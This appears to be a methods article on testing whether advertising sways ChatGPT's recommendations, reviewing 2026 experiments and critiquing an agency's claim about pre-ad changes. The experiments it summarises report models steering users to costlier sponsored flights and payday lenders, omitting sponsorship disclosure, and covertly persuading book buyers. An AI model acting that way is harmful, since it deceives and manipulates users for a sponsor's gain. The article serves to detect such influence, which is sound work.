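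*Category questions* name a type of product but no brand, such as "What are the best running shoes under $100?" These should make up most of the test, because they give every brand a chance to appear and, according to Evertune's figures, including a price limit makes ads more likely. Phrases like "where to buy" also make ads more likely, but they may lead ChatGPT to recommend shops instead of shoes.

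*Head-to-head questions* name both brands: "Should a beginner buy Alderway or Brindle running shoes?" Almost every answer will mention both, so a mention rate is useless. The tester should record which brand the answer recommends, and ask half the questions with the names reversed in case ChatGPT favours whichever comes first. The ad below the answer may come from neither brand. In Seer's data, only 7.3% of answers to questions about a brand carried that brand's ad, and one competitor ran an ad that began "Looking Beyond" followed by the name of the brand in the question.

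The test needs several phrasings of each request because small changes in wording can matter more than they should. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) examined how language models judge whether an ad suits a query. Ads for engineering jobs scored 0.893 when the query gave an age range of 22 to 35, but only 0.373 when it mentioned young adults, although the two descriptions cover much the same people. The tester should also avoid words from the advertiser's own ads. If Alderway sells itself as "the forgiving first shoe", a question about forgiving first shoes would help Alderway in both arms and leave less room for ads to make a difference.

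### Subtracting the ordinary difference

With the pairs chosen, the tester can calculate the *difference in differences*. This is the gap between the arms for the advertiser, minus the gap between the arms for its comparison brand:

D = (A_on − A_off) − (C_on − C_off)

A is the advertiser's mention rate, and C is the comparison brand's. "On" means Free accounts with ads on, and "off" means Free accounts with Ads-Free. Suppose the category questions produce these results.

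| | Ads on | Ads-Free | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alderway (advertises) | 66% | 60% | 6 |
| Brindle (doesn't advertise) | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Alderway's lead in points | 6 | 2 | 4 |

ChatGPT recommends Alderway six percentage points more often when ads are on. It also recommends Brindle, which has bought no ads, two points more often. Something else about the Ads-Free setting, such as slightly shorter answers, probably lowers both brands' mention rates. Subtracting Brindle's gap from Alderway's gives an estimated advertising effect of four points.

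The bottom row gives the same result by comparing the two brands directly. Alderway leads Brindle by two points with ads off, perhaps because it is slightly better known, and by six points with ads on. Only the four-point increase counts as possible evidence of influence, because subtracting the original lead removes the effect of Alderway's ordinary popularity.

The tester then averages D over all pairs of brands and runs the permutation test on that average, swapping whole accounts between the arms as before. For head-to-head questions, Alderway's gap between the arms alone is a better measure than D. If the answer always picks one of the two brands, every extra recommendation for Alderway is one fewer for Brindle, so subtracting Brindle's gap would count the same change twice.

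The calculation assumes that, without any influence from ads, the gap between the arms would be the same for both brands, which is why matching on the mention rate matters. Suppose ads have no effect, but answers with ads on are longer and mention every brand 10% more often. Alderway would rise from 60% to 66%, Brindle from 58% to about 64% and Dunmoor from 22% to about 24%. Alderway would show no special gain compared with Brindle, but would seem to have gained four points from advertising if compared with Dunmoor.

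After choosing the comparison brands, the tester should collect fresh answers from both arms rather than reuse the answers that guided the choice as the Ads-Free half of the test. A tester who looks through many brands for one with a mention rate near 60% will sometimes pick a brand whose rate just happened to be high in that batch. Suppose Brindle's true rate is 53% in both arms, but the first batch of Ads-Free answers showed 58%. Reusing that batch would give Brindle a gap of −5 points. Subtracting −5 would add five points to D, which would look like an effect of advertising even though there was none.

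One check on the method is to run the same calculation on pairs in which neither brand seems to advertise, such as Brindle and another mid-priced shoe brand. D should be close to zero for these pairs. If it is often four points in either direction, Alderway's four points are unremarkable.

### Hidden advertisers, crowded answers and short campaigns

A comparison brand may turn out to be advertising after all. If ads raise the mention rate of every advertiser by the same amount *e*, and a share *u* of the comparison brands are advertisers that the tester hasn't spotted, then on average:

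D = e × (1 − u)

If the true effect is ten points and 30% of the comparison brands are hidden advertisers, the tester would measure seven points. Mistaking advertisers for non-advertisers makes influence look smaller but can't make it appear where there is none, so the mistake matters most when a tester finds no effect and wants to say that OpenAI is keeping its promise. Continuing to record ads during the main test will expose some of the hidden advertisers. The tester should decide beforehand what to do if a comparison brand appears in an ad. The simplest rule is to drop its pair from the calculation.

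Brands also compete for places in an answer, which pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose ChatGPT always recommends exactly four shoe brands and ads raise Alderway's mention rate by ten points. Other brands must then lose ten points between them. If five rivals share the loss equally, Brindle loses two points and D is 12. If Brindle bears the whole loss, D is 20, twice Alderway's gain. This competition exaggerates the effect of ads but doesn't produce a false alarm, because no brand would lose a place if ads had no influence. A tester who finds an effect should report Alderway's own gap alongside D and check which brands were mentioned less often.

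Crowding is more of a problem when most of the brands in a category advertise. If an answer has room for only four brands and already includes the four advertisers, none of them can gain a place. One advertiser's gain may also be another's loss, so the average across advertisers hardly changes. Categories where perhaps half of the prominent brands advertise are easier to test. The comparison brands could also come from a neighbouring category, such as walking shoes, with separate questions for each category. They would no longer lose places to Alderway, but they would be less similar to it, which would make the assumption of equal gaps harder to defend.

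The set of advertisers also changes over time. The marketing consultant Neil Patel's index of ChatGPT advertisers classed 36% as one-time advertisers. Writesonic (2026), whose tracker covers ads up to 30 November, lists several brands first seen that month, including the speaker maker Sonos. A December test that relied on a September list could therefore treat Sonos as a comparison brand.

If Alderway advertised for only two weeks of a four-week test, and the ads raised its mention rate by ten points while they ran, the average increase over the whole test would be five points. To account for this, the tester can count Alderway's ads in the ad-enabled arm each week and calculate D separately for the weeks when they ran. The tester has to choose those weeks by the ads alone, because choosing them by how often ChatGPT recommended Alderway would make random variation look like an effect of the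 ads.

A campaign that starts partway through can even help. Suppose D is close to zero for two weeks, then rises to six points when Alderway's ads begin and stays there. A lasting difference between the two brands, or between the two groups of accounts, could not easily explain that change. A new shoe or a burst of good reviews that coincided with the campaign should have raised Alderway's mention rate in the Ads-Free accounts as well. The evidence would be stronger still if D fell back when the ads stopped, although an effect of Alderway having been a customer, rather than of having an ad on screen, might outlast the campaign.

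## Laboratory experiments in which the model is told to favour a sponsor

If a tester follows this plan and finds that D, advertisers' extra gain over similar brands, is close to zero, ads may have no influence, or the tester's measures may be unable to detect it. To find out which, the tester needs some *known-positive cases*, answers in which commercial influence is certainly present. If the same measures fail to detect influence in those answers, a null result from ChatGPT is very weak evidence that ads have no influence. Known-positive cases also show what influence looks like, which helps the tester decide what to record.

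Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers, so researchers can't get these cases from ChatGPT. Several teams have made their own in 2026, usually by telling a model to favour a sponsor.

### Flights from sponsoring airlines

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues had 23 models play the assistant on a flight-booking website. The standing instructions named three sponsoring airlines, which the team drew at random for each trial, and asked the model to favour them without strictly requiring it. A customer asked to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, so the sponsored one was usually more than twice as expensive. The team ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

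Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. They recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off, such as a neurosurgeon (64.1% on average), than to those with jobs such as warehouse work (48.6%).

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. The team recorded whether the model interrupted the purchase to bring up the sponsored flight. If it did, another model judged whether the answer described the sponsored flight more favourably, left out its price, or failed to say that the airline was a sponsor. The table gives simple averages over customer types and reasoning settings. The last three columns cover only answers that brought up the sponsored flight.

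| Model | Recommended sponsored flight | Interrupted purchase | Favourable description | No price | No mention of sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

The paper is inconsistent about how often Claude interrupted a purchase. The rates in its text, 28% for poorer customers and 50% for richer ones, are well below those in the detailed results used for the 74% figure here.

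The models' ranking depends heavily on the measure. Claude was the least likely of the five to recommend the sponsored flight and almost never praised it, but it hardly ever told the customer about the sponsorship. Grok praised the sponsored flight nearly every time, yet disclosed the sponsorship more often than the others. A tester who recorded only one of these behaviours could easily miss influence that appeared in another. The team found no false statements about either flight, so checking for them would not have revealed any influence.

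How often a model promotes a sponsor also depends on the subject. When a user asked for help with a maths problem, GPT-5.1 solved it and never mentioned the study services that its instructions told it to promote. But it recommended sponsored payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost, 71% of the time when a user was short of money. Finding no influence on answers about running shoes therefore doesn't show that there is none on answers about suitcases or coffee machines.

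View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objected that the models were following instructions, and that the study was not evidence that ChatGPT or its rivals steer users. This is correct, but the experiment is still useful for checking a test, because the check only requires that the influence be present. It also suggested that a richer customer might reasonably pay more for a better airline. This is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the team chose the sponsors at random, so the sponsored airline was no more likely to be the better one.

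A bigger problem for a tester is that Wu and colleagues report no trials without a sponsor. Some models might occasionally suggest the expensive flight anyway, so it is unclear how much of Claude's 28%, for example, came from the instruction.

*CAVEAT* (2026) does include this baseline. It studied AI agents shopping on a simulated website. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time when the site's search results had no sponsored listings, but only 63.3% of the time when sponsored products took slots near the top. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 out of 60 to 48 out of 60. Commercial influence can therefore reach a model through the pages it reads, even when its instructions contain nothing unusual.

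### Repeating the experiment on twelve models

In *Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and reproduced the main result. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

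Other patterns also reappeared. All ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off. As in the original study, the size of the website's commission had almost no effect on GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight by five percentage points or less, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The two OpenAI models named payday lenders or loans in all 200 trials with users who needed money. The program that counted these mentions would also have counted warnings against such loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare.

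Some results did not match those of the original study. When the customer had already chosen a flight, GPT-3.5 mentioned the sponsored one in 11% of trials, compared with 73% to 86% in the original. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, which Maier and colleagues compare with an original rate of about 71%. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model while keeping its name.

The real gap for GPT-4o is probably larger, because the reproduction seems to compare figures on two different scales. It reports that GPT-3.5's underlying tendency to recommend the sponsored flight was 0.81, close to the original 0.86. But the 0.81 is the natural logarithm of the odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%. The 0.86 appears to be a probability, because the original paper gives Claude 4.5 Opus a value of 0.00 in a test where the model apparently never recommended the sponsored flight,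 and a log-odds of 0 would mean that it did so half the time. If so, the original figures for GPT-4o average almost 90%, about twice the rate in the reproduction.

Maier and colleagues' early mistakes are the best argument for known-positive cases. Their first program reported that models recommended the sponsored flight in only 4.7% of trials. The model that judged the answers used its whole 64-token limit on reasoning and returned no verdict, so the program recorded the trials as unclear. The team knew something was wrong because the published results had led them to expect about 65%. Someone testing ads in ChatGPT would have no such expectation, and might report a broken program's result as evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise.

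A second mistake made it look as if models failed to disclose a sponsorship in 3% of cases, when the original study had suggested about 96%. The judge had read the model's private reasoning along with its answer, and it counted the word "sponsoring" in the reasoning as disclosure to the user. Judges should be given only the text that the user would see.

The choice of judge can change the results, even among judges that work. Three models judged the same 1,000 replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. A tester who used different judges for the ad-enabled and ad-free answers could therefore report a gap of 24 points when the true rates were the same. The same version of the same judge should score both sets of answers, preferably in random order.

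The reproduction takes its title from a remedy it tested, a sentence added to the customer's message that asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero on the two from OpenAI. The table may have contributed little to this drop, because the sentence also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table reduced the rate to 2.4% on the downloadable models and 6.5% on OpenAI's.

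"Which running shoes under $100 would you recommend?" leaves the model free to favour a sponsor, but "What is the cheapest pair of running shoes with good reviews?" leaves it much less room because it specifies how to choose the shoes. A test made up of questions like the second could find no influence even if sponsors were often influencing the answers ordinary users get.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

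Maier and colleagues ran each trial with and without the extra sentence so they could compare the results in pairs. In 465 of the 1,000 pairs, the model recommended the sponsored flight only without the sentence; in six, it did so only with the sentence. *McNemar's test* uses only the pairs whose results differ to assess a difference between the two conditions.

Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, used the test to measure the effect of commission on simulated travel agents. One model acted as the agent and wrote messages recommending travel packages, under instructions to maximise commission. A second model acted as the traveller and read two messages about the same package at different times, the agent's message and a plain statement of the facts. It scored how well the package seemed to fit, how much it trusted the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase felt. A fixed formula then determined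 whether the traveller accepted, based on these scores, the package's value and price, and the traveller's budget.

The main test had 143 pairs.

| | Accepted after plain message | Refused after plain message |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted after agent's message** | 69 | 12 |
| **Refused after agent's message** | 1 | 61 |

The traveller accepted 81 of the 143 packages after the agent's message (56.6%) and 70 after the plain one (49.0%), a difference of 7.7 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 12 packages the traveller accepted only after the agent's message and the 1 accepted only after the plain one, since (12 − 1)/143 is 7.7%.

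If the type of message made no difference, each of the 13 disagreeing pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With b pairs in one direction and c in the other, the exact two-sided p-value is:

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. If b and c are equal, p is 1. For 12 against 1, p is 2 × (1 + 13)/8,192, or 0.3%, so a split this lopsided would rarely happen by chance.

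In the earlier running-shoe example, ads raised Alderway's mention rate by ten points, and the disagreeing pairs split 28 to 18. The same test gives a p-value of about 18%, so this result from 100 pairs would not be convincing evidence of influence, even though the influence in the example is real.

A test with few disagreeing pairs is weak, however many pairs there are in total. When Liu used a different model as the traveller, only five of the 143 pairs disagreed. All five favoured the agent's message, but five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so the result could not have reached the usual 5% threshold, which requires at least six disagreeing pairs. Liu then ran a larger test of 270 pairs, in which eight pairs disagreed and all favoured the agent's message, for a p-value of 0.8%. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the same result from a test planned from the start,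 because collecting more data only after a near miss makes a false positive more likely.

McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs. Pairs from the same few ChatGPT accounts are not independent, so the permutation test should remain the main test. McNemar's test is better suited to known-positive cases that a tester creates through the API, where each question can be a separate trial.

The definition of a pair can also change the result. Liu matched results by scenario, traveller and package. Some of these combinations were run several times with different random seeds or different amounts of information about the traveller's preferences, and the main analysis kept only the last run of each. Also requiring the seed and the amount of information to match kept these runs separate and produced 409 pairs instead of 143. Liu notes that this changed the size of the effect but doesn't give the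 new figures in that note, though the data are public.

A tester who puts a question to both arms of a ChatGPT comparison several times faces the same choice. With five answers from each arm, the tester could pair the first with the first, the second with the second and so on, or keep only the last pair. It is best to decide how to compare the answers before collecting any, and to use all of them.

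The 7.7 points also don't measure how far commission sways travellers in general, because Liu chose packages that the traveller was close to accepting or refusing, where a message was most likely to change the decision. The two messages also differed in more than their sales language, because the plain one stated the commission rate and may have been shorter.

### How seldom people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested real people, whereas TourMart's travellers were simulated. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2.

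The experiment had five versions. In the first, a search engine moved sponsored books up its results. In the second, a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the third, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The fourth used the same instructions but showed participants a warning and a "Sponsored" label. In the fifth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

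Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of these guesses that were right, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books moved up | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
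| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They chose sponsored books only slightly more often when the chat listed those books first than when they used the search engine, but nearly three times as often when the model was told to persuade them. The warning and label made no statistically clear difference to what people chose. That comparison is slightly less reliable than the others, because the labelled and concealed versions ran about three weeks after the first three.

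Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it was also trying to hide the persuasion. The published scores imply that about 12% of people using the search engine also reported bias, even though the search engine had barely affected their choices. Counting reports of bias would therefore have made the hidden persuasion look much like the search engine, even though the persuasion nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

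User complaints about ChatGPT would be an even worse substitute for measurement. Salvi and colleagues asked every participant directly about bias, whereas most ChatGPT users will never be asked. A user also sees only one answer and can't tell which brands it would have included without ads. Many complaints could be mistaken, because a recommendation can trigger the ad below it. Complaints can suggest which products to test, but the number of complaints can't settle whether ads influence the answers.

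Influence may also appear in how much a chatbot writes about a sponsored product and how it describes the alternatives. The persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and 29 more when it was concealing its aim. It praised nearly all the sponsored books, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot had attached warnings to the alternatives or described them flatly. The researchers did not control which tactics the chatbot used, so these tactics may not have caused the choices.

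A mention rate would miss most of this. Counting the words about each brand would catch some of it. The count is easy to automate, and a tester can compare it between arms in the same way as a mention rate. Warnings are also worth coding, especially those about brands that don't advertise.

People who had chosen a book under persuasion were about as willing as the others to keep it instead of taking a dollar. By this rough measure, influence does not necessarily leave people with something they value less. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) similarly notes that the product a model selects does not show how much the user benefits from it. A test of ChatGPT's answers can detect a change in its advice, but showing that the change harmed anyone would require other evidence.

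### Making known-positive cases for shopping questions

None of these experiments tested the ads in ChatGPT. Researchers ran the models through APIs or in simulations, and wrote the instructions or designed the shops themselves. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that most research on AI shopping advice relies on APIs and on questions that researchers wrote. The experiments show that companies could steer these models, but they don't show that any company does. OpenAI's promise rules out this kind of instruction to favour sponsors, so the 50% for GPT-5.1 does not predict what a tester will find in an ad-enabled account.

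A tester can, however, use this method to check the measures before the main test. For example, the tester could send 500 shopping questions to GPT-5.6 Luna through the API, once with no special instructions and once with an instruction to favour Alderway where it suits the user. If the mention rate, the order of brands and the number of words about Alderway all look the same in both sets, either the instruction didn't change the answers or the measures missed the change. Reading a few dozen answers should show which.

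Models don't always follow instructions, so it is worth checking that the instruction worked. In TourMart, 55.9% of the messages from the agent supposed to maximise commission were refusals or hedged so heavily that Liu's program classed them as refusals.

Detecting an obvious bias is too easy a test of the measures, so the tester should also create weaker cases. One way is to replace a random fifth of the ordinary answers with steered ones. If Alderway appears in 60% of the ordinary answers and 95% of the steered ones, the mixed set should have a mention rate of about 67% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95), and the measures should find a gap of roughly seven points. Another way is to tell the model to name the same brands as usual but describe Alderway's competitors less warmly. The mention rate should then stay about the same, and the tester can see whether the other measures detect the difference.

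General scores for answer quality are unlikely to show whether advertising has changed a chatbot's answers, because a chatbot can favour a sponsor's products and still do just as well on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling a chatbot to work ads into its replies lowered its results on certain standard benchmarks by only about 2%.

Because answers from the API differ from those on the website, the tester should repeat a small part of the check in ChatGPT itself. The tester can add a request to favour Alderway to the custom instructions on a spare Free account. This produces biased answers in the same format as the real test, with the same web search and the same ads underneath. It imitates influence by OpenAI imperfectly, since ChatGPT may openly refer to the user's stated preference. The tester can also find out before the real test whether the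 program that removes the ads from each page removes part of the answer too, or leaves an Alderway ad in.

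## A before-and-after claim, and influence that reaches every plan

Comparing an ad-enabled account with an ad-free one can't reveal a change that OpenAI made to both. Detecting such a change requires comparing ChatGPT's recent answers with older ones. The marketing agency Seer Interactive did this in early 2026 and concluded that OpenAI had altered ChatGPT for the sake of advertising before anyone had seen an ad.

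Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* looks back at 206,412 ChatGPT answers that the agency tracked for 43 brands between 14 November 2025 and 22 January 2026. Around 1 December, the average number of citations per answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4. OpenAI announced its plans for ads 46 days later, on 16 January. By then, according to Seer, 55.8% of the brands had lost visibility, which seems to mean the share of answers that mentioned them. Seer calls the pattern a "smoking gun".

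The claim has reasonable support. The number of citations nearly doubled, across too many answers for chance to be a plausible explanation. A company that plans to sell ads beside shopping advice also has a motive to first make that advice longer and have it mention more products. Reuters' *OpenAI to improve ChatGPT and delay initiatives like advertising, report says* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI was already testing several types of ads in early December, including some related to online shopping. Reshaping answers to attract ads would break OpenAI's broader promise even if it favoured no particular advertiser.

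### What else could have changed the answers

Seer had no comparison group that the supposed cause could not have affected, so anything else that changed in those weeks could explain its figures. On 1 December, the day Seer gives for the rise in citations, Sam Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he also told them to delay other work, including advertising. The memo can't have doubled the citations on the day he sent it, but it suggests that OpenAI had pressing reasons unrelated to ads for improving its answers. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, promised a series of releases "fairly soon" at an event that Fortune (2025) covered on 9 December, and the company released a new model, GPT-5.2, two days later. If OpenAI was improving ChatGPT's search, one would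 expect the chatbot to cite more web pages whether or not the company planned to sell ads.

The web changed too. Seer's baseline lasts only 17 days and ends just after Black Friday, and the following weeks were full of Christmas gift guides that ChatGPT could find and cite.

The questions may also have changed. Seer sorts them by stage, and reports that the share seeking advice grew by 2.1 percentage points and the share evaluating options by 5.5, while a low-intent "other" category shrank by 10.9. Seer takes this as a sign that ChatGPT was prioritizing commercial questions, but ChatGPT doesn't choose the questions that a tracking tool sends it. Unless Seer assigns the stages by reading the answers, the tracked questions seem to have become more commercial, which could alter both citations and visibility. A change in the questions can't explain the whole rise in citations, though. Even if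 each new question drew 20 more citations than the one it replaced, replacing 10.9% of the questions would add only about 2.2 to the average, and the actual increase was 4.7.

The brand figure is much weaker evidence than the citation figure. Of the 43 brands, 24 (55.8%) lost visibility and 19 did not. If each brand were equally likely to gain or lose visibility, 24 or more would lose it about 27% of the time. Seer's averages also don't fit its claim of growing scarcity very well.

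| Period | Average visibility | Seer's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 14–30 November | 41.3% | Normal operation |
| December | 46.2% | OpenAI tests the new algorithm |
| 1–15 January | 43.7% | OpenAI re-ranks brands to create scarcity |
| 16 January | 46.0% | Possibly a "showcase" to limit the backlash |
| After the announcement | 37.3% | The new normal |

Visibility was higher in December and early January than in November, and it averaged 37.3% over the five days before the announcement. If Seer collected about the same number of answers every day, visibility must have been near 47% until 10 January and then dropped by almost ten points. The drop came about six weeks after citations rose, and the two changes may well have had different causes.

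Seer has an explanation for every row of the table, whether visibility rose or fell, which makes its claim hard to refute. This can easily happen when the analysis starts after the data are in. Seer looked at citations, visibility, rankings, question stages, types of source and a one-day spike. If someone tested 20 outcomes with no real change, there would still be an 18% chance of finding at least one p-value below 1%. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested would not affect the rise in citations, but it would weaken the results with p-values close to 1%, such as those for brand visibility and question stages.

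The 43 brands came from Seer's own tracking, and the page describes them as client data. Companies that hire an agency to track their place in chatbot answers are often trying to improve it, so their visibility can change because of their own work. The page ends by offering readers the tracking service, and Seer also recommends ChatGPT ads to its clients. The claim that unpaid visibility shrinks just as ads arrive helps to sell both, so the analysis needs careful checking, though this doesn't justify rejecting the data.

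On this evidence, the way ChatGPT cited sources probably changed around the start of December, but Seer has not shown that advertising was the reason. Seer could learn more from the same data by checking whether visibility changed differently for brands that later bought ads than for those that didn't.

### Why the ad-free arm would move as well

Seer's claim is weak, but the kind of influence it describes is possible, and a comparison of plans would not detect it. Suppose *b* is the mention rate Alderway would have without any influence, *s* is an increase that reaches every plan, and *e* is an increase that reaches only ad-enabled accounts. The gap between the arms is then:

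(b + s + e) − (b + s) = e

If OpenAI's search system favoured advertisers for everyone and raised Alderway's mention rate from 60% to 70%, the rate would be 70% in both arms and the gap would be zero. The difference in differences would also be zero, because Brindle's rate would be the same in both arms too. Matching can help hide the influence, because a tester looking for a brand with Alderway's ad-free mention rate would choose one that reaches 70% on its own merits, and the two would appear equal.

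Advertising could influence the model's answers without anyone instructing it to favour a sponsor. OpenAI could train a model on users' reactions, including clicks on ads. It could also test two candidate models and keep the one that brought in more advertising revenue. In that second case, advertising would have affected what ChatGPT recommends even though the training used no data about ads. The effect would reach Plus as well as Free if both plans used that model or models developed from it.

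Influence could also come through the choice of sources. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI has an agreement for real-time access to Reddit's data, and another with the publisher Axel Springer that covers Politico and Business Insider. These commercial deals can affect every plan's answers, but they are not advertising in ChatGPT, so a tester who found more Reddit citations would need further evidence before linking them to ads. Seer treats a rise in Reddit citations as a sign of preparation for advertising because Reddit carries ads, but those ads earn money for Reddit, not OpenAI.

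### Archived answers and campaign dates

To look for influence that reaches every plan, the tester needs answers from before a brand began advertising. Ad-free accounts are the best place to look for a change, because an ad on the screen can't be the cause there. Suppose Alderway starts advertising in March and the tester has saved answers from Ads-Free accounts in February and April.

| | February | April | Change in points |
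|---|---|---|---|
| Alderway (starts advertising in March) | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| Brindle (doesn't advertise) | 58% | 62% | 4 |

Both brands gained, perhaps because a new model names more brands in each answer. Alderway gained six points more than the other brand, and this difference is the estimate of influence. Comparing plans in April would not have shown this effect.

The estimate assumes that the two brands would have changed equally if Alderway had not advertised. This is harder to defend than the similar assumption when two arms are compared at the same moment, because companies don't choose campaign dates at random. They often advertise when they have a new product, which also brings reviews that ChatGPT can find. Some advertise because they have been doing badly, and a brand that has had an unusually poor month tends to recover anyway. Several months of older answers help with both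 problems. A split that begins in March, after Alderway and Brindle rose and fell together from September to February, is more convincing evidence of an advertising effect than one that was already under way.

The archived answers must also come from the same questions, plan and region as the new ones, and the same program should search both sets for brand names. Few such archives exist, but anyone can start one now, and answers saved this month can serve as the "before" data for any brand that begins advertising next year.

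Several campaigns that start at different times provide stronger evidence than one campaign, because a new model or a change to search happens on a single date. Suppose five shoe brands start advertising in five different months, and each rises in the ad-free accounts soon after its own start. The tester can calculate the average rise for all 120 ways of assigning the five dates to the five brands. If the real assignment gives the largest rise, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. The calculation assumes that the dates were assigned at random, so it doesn't rule out new products or publicity that arrived with each campaign. The dates on which the ads stopped can help separate the effect of the ads from that of publicity, because good reviews stay online after a campaign ends.

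How soon an effect appears depends on its source. OpenAI could change search rankings within days of a campaign's start, and change them back afterwards. An effect of training would appear only when OpenAI released the next model, perhaps months later, and would outlast the campaign. Since one release might favour hundreds of advertisers at once, the tester would learn very little from the campaign dates. The tester would do better to compare how answers changed between the old model and the new one for brands that had advertised before the new model's training and for similar brands that hadn't.

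### The launch country by country

OpenAI introduced ads in different countries at different times, which looks like a natural experiment. Ads began in the United States on 9 February. On 26 March, OpenAI announced that Canada, Australia and New Zealand would follow in the coming weeks, so Americans could see ads for at least six weeks before Canadians could. It made a similar announcement on 7 May for the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and the 31 European markets followed on 24 August.

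A tester with archived answers from January and March could subtract the change in Canada from the change in the United States. This assumes that, without ads, advertisers' brands would have gained or lost equally in both countries, so an American sale or a Canadian shortage could distort the result. The tester also needs the dates when ads actually started. If ads reached Canada three weeks after the announcement, but the tester counted the first six weeks after it as the period with ads, half of those answers would predate the launch and dilute any effect.

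The comparison also assumes that ads in the United States had no effect on answers in Canada, so it cannot detect influence that reaches everyone. If both countries use the same model, and OpenAI trained it in a way that favours advertisers, Alderway will rise from 60% to 70% in Toronto on the same day as in Chicago. Subtracting one change from the other gives zero, as it does when comparing two plans. Comparing launch dates can reveal only influence that varies by country, such as ads matched to individual answers, local search rankings, or standing instructions that OpenAI writes for one market.

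Some existing archives would serve that narrower purpose. *Ask Again* collected its ChatGPT answers for Germany and the United States in July, after ads had started in America but before they reached Europe. If OpenAI's European launch included Germany, repeating the product questions now would show whether advertisers had gained more in Germany than in the United States. ChatGPT's default model for Free users changed in August, but subtracting the American change from the German one should remove most of the new model's effect, provided the model treats German and American shopping questions alike. New archives are becoming harder to make because fewer countries remain without ads.

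### What OpenAI's own records could add

OpenAI could run a much better experiment than any outsider. Before the model started writing, it could randomly select some requests from ad-enabled accounts and stop the ad system from receiving those conversations. The two sets of answers would come from the same accounts with the same model, limits and tools, so none of the problems with the Ads-Free setting would arise. Doing this for even 1% of shopping questions for a week would produce far more answers than 40 accounts could collect in a year. If Alderway's mention rate were the same with and without the ad system, that would be strong evidence that matched ads don't affect individual answers.

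This experiment would miss standing instructions that favour advertisers in every ad-enabled account, because the instructions would apply to both sets of answers. Logs could reveal such instructions if they recorded, for each answer, the exact model version, the full standing instructions, the available tools and the pages the search returned. An investigator could then compare these records for Free accounts with ads on and off, instead of inferring the differences from what ChatGPT recommends. Such logs would also have settled much of the argument about December 2025 by showing what OpenAI changed around the first of the month.

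OpenAI could also offer evidence that the model writes its answers without access to ad data. Access records could show which systems the chat model can read from, and an investigator could rerun a sample of saved requests on computers with no connection to the ad system. The wording might differ, but the mention rates should match over thousands of requests. The investigator would have to choose the sample, because a company could otherwise pick requests it knew to be harmless.

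Even if ads were kept completely separate from the model as it wrote an answer, they could still have influenced its training. To rule that out, an investigator would need to know what data OpenAI trained the model on and how it chose between candidate models, including whether ad revenue played any part. To test for influence through search, OpenAI could randomise brands instead of requests. It might take 200 new advertisers, start a random half of the campaigns at once and delay the rest by a month, then compare the two groups' mention rates on every plan. Any favour that reached all users within the month would show up as a gap between the groups, but comparing plans or countries couldn't reveal it.

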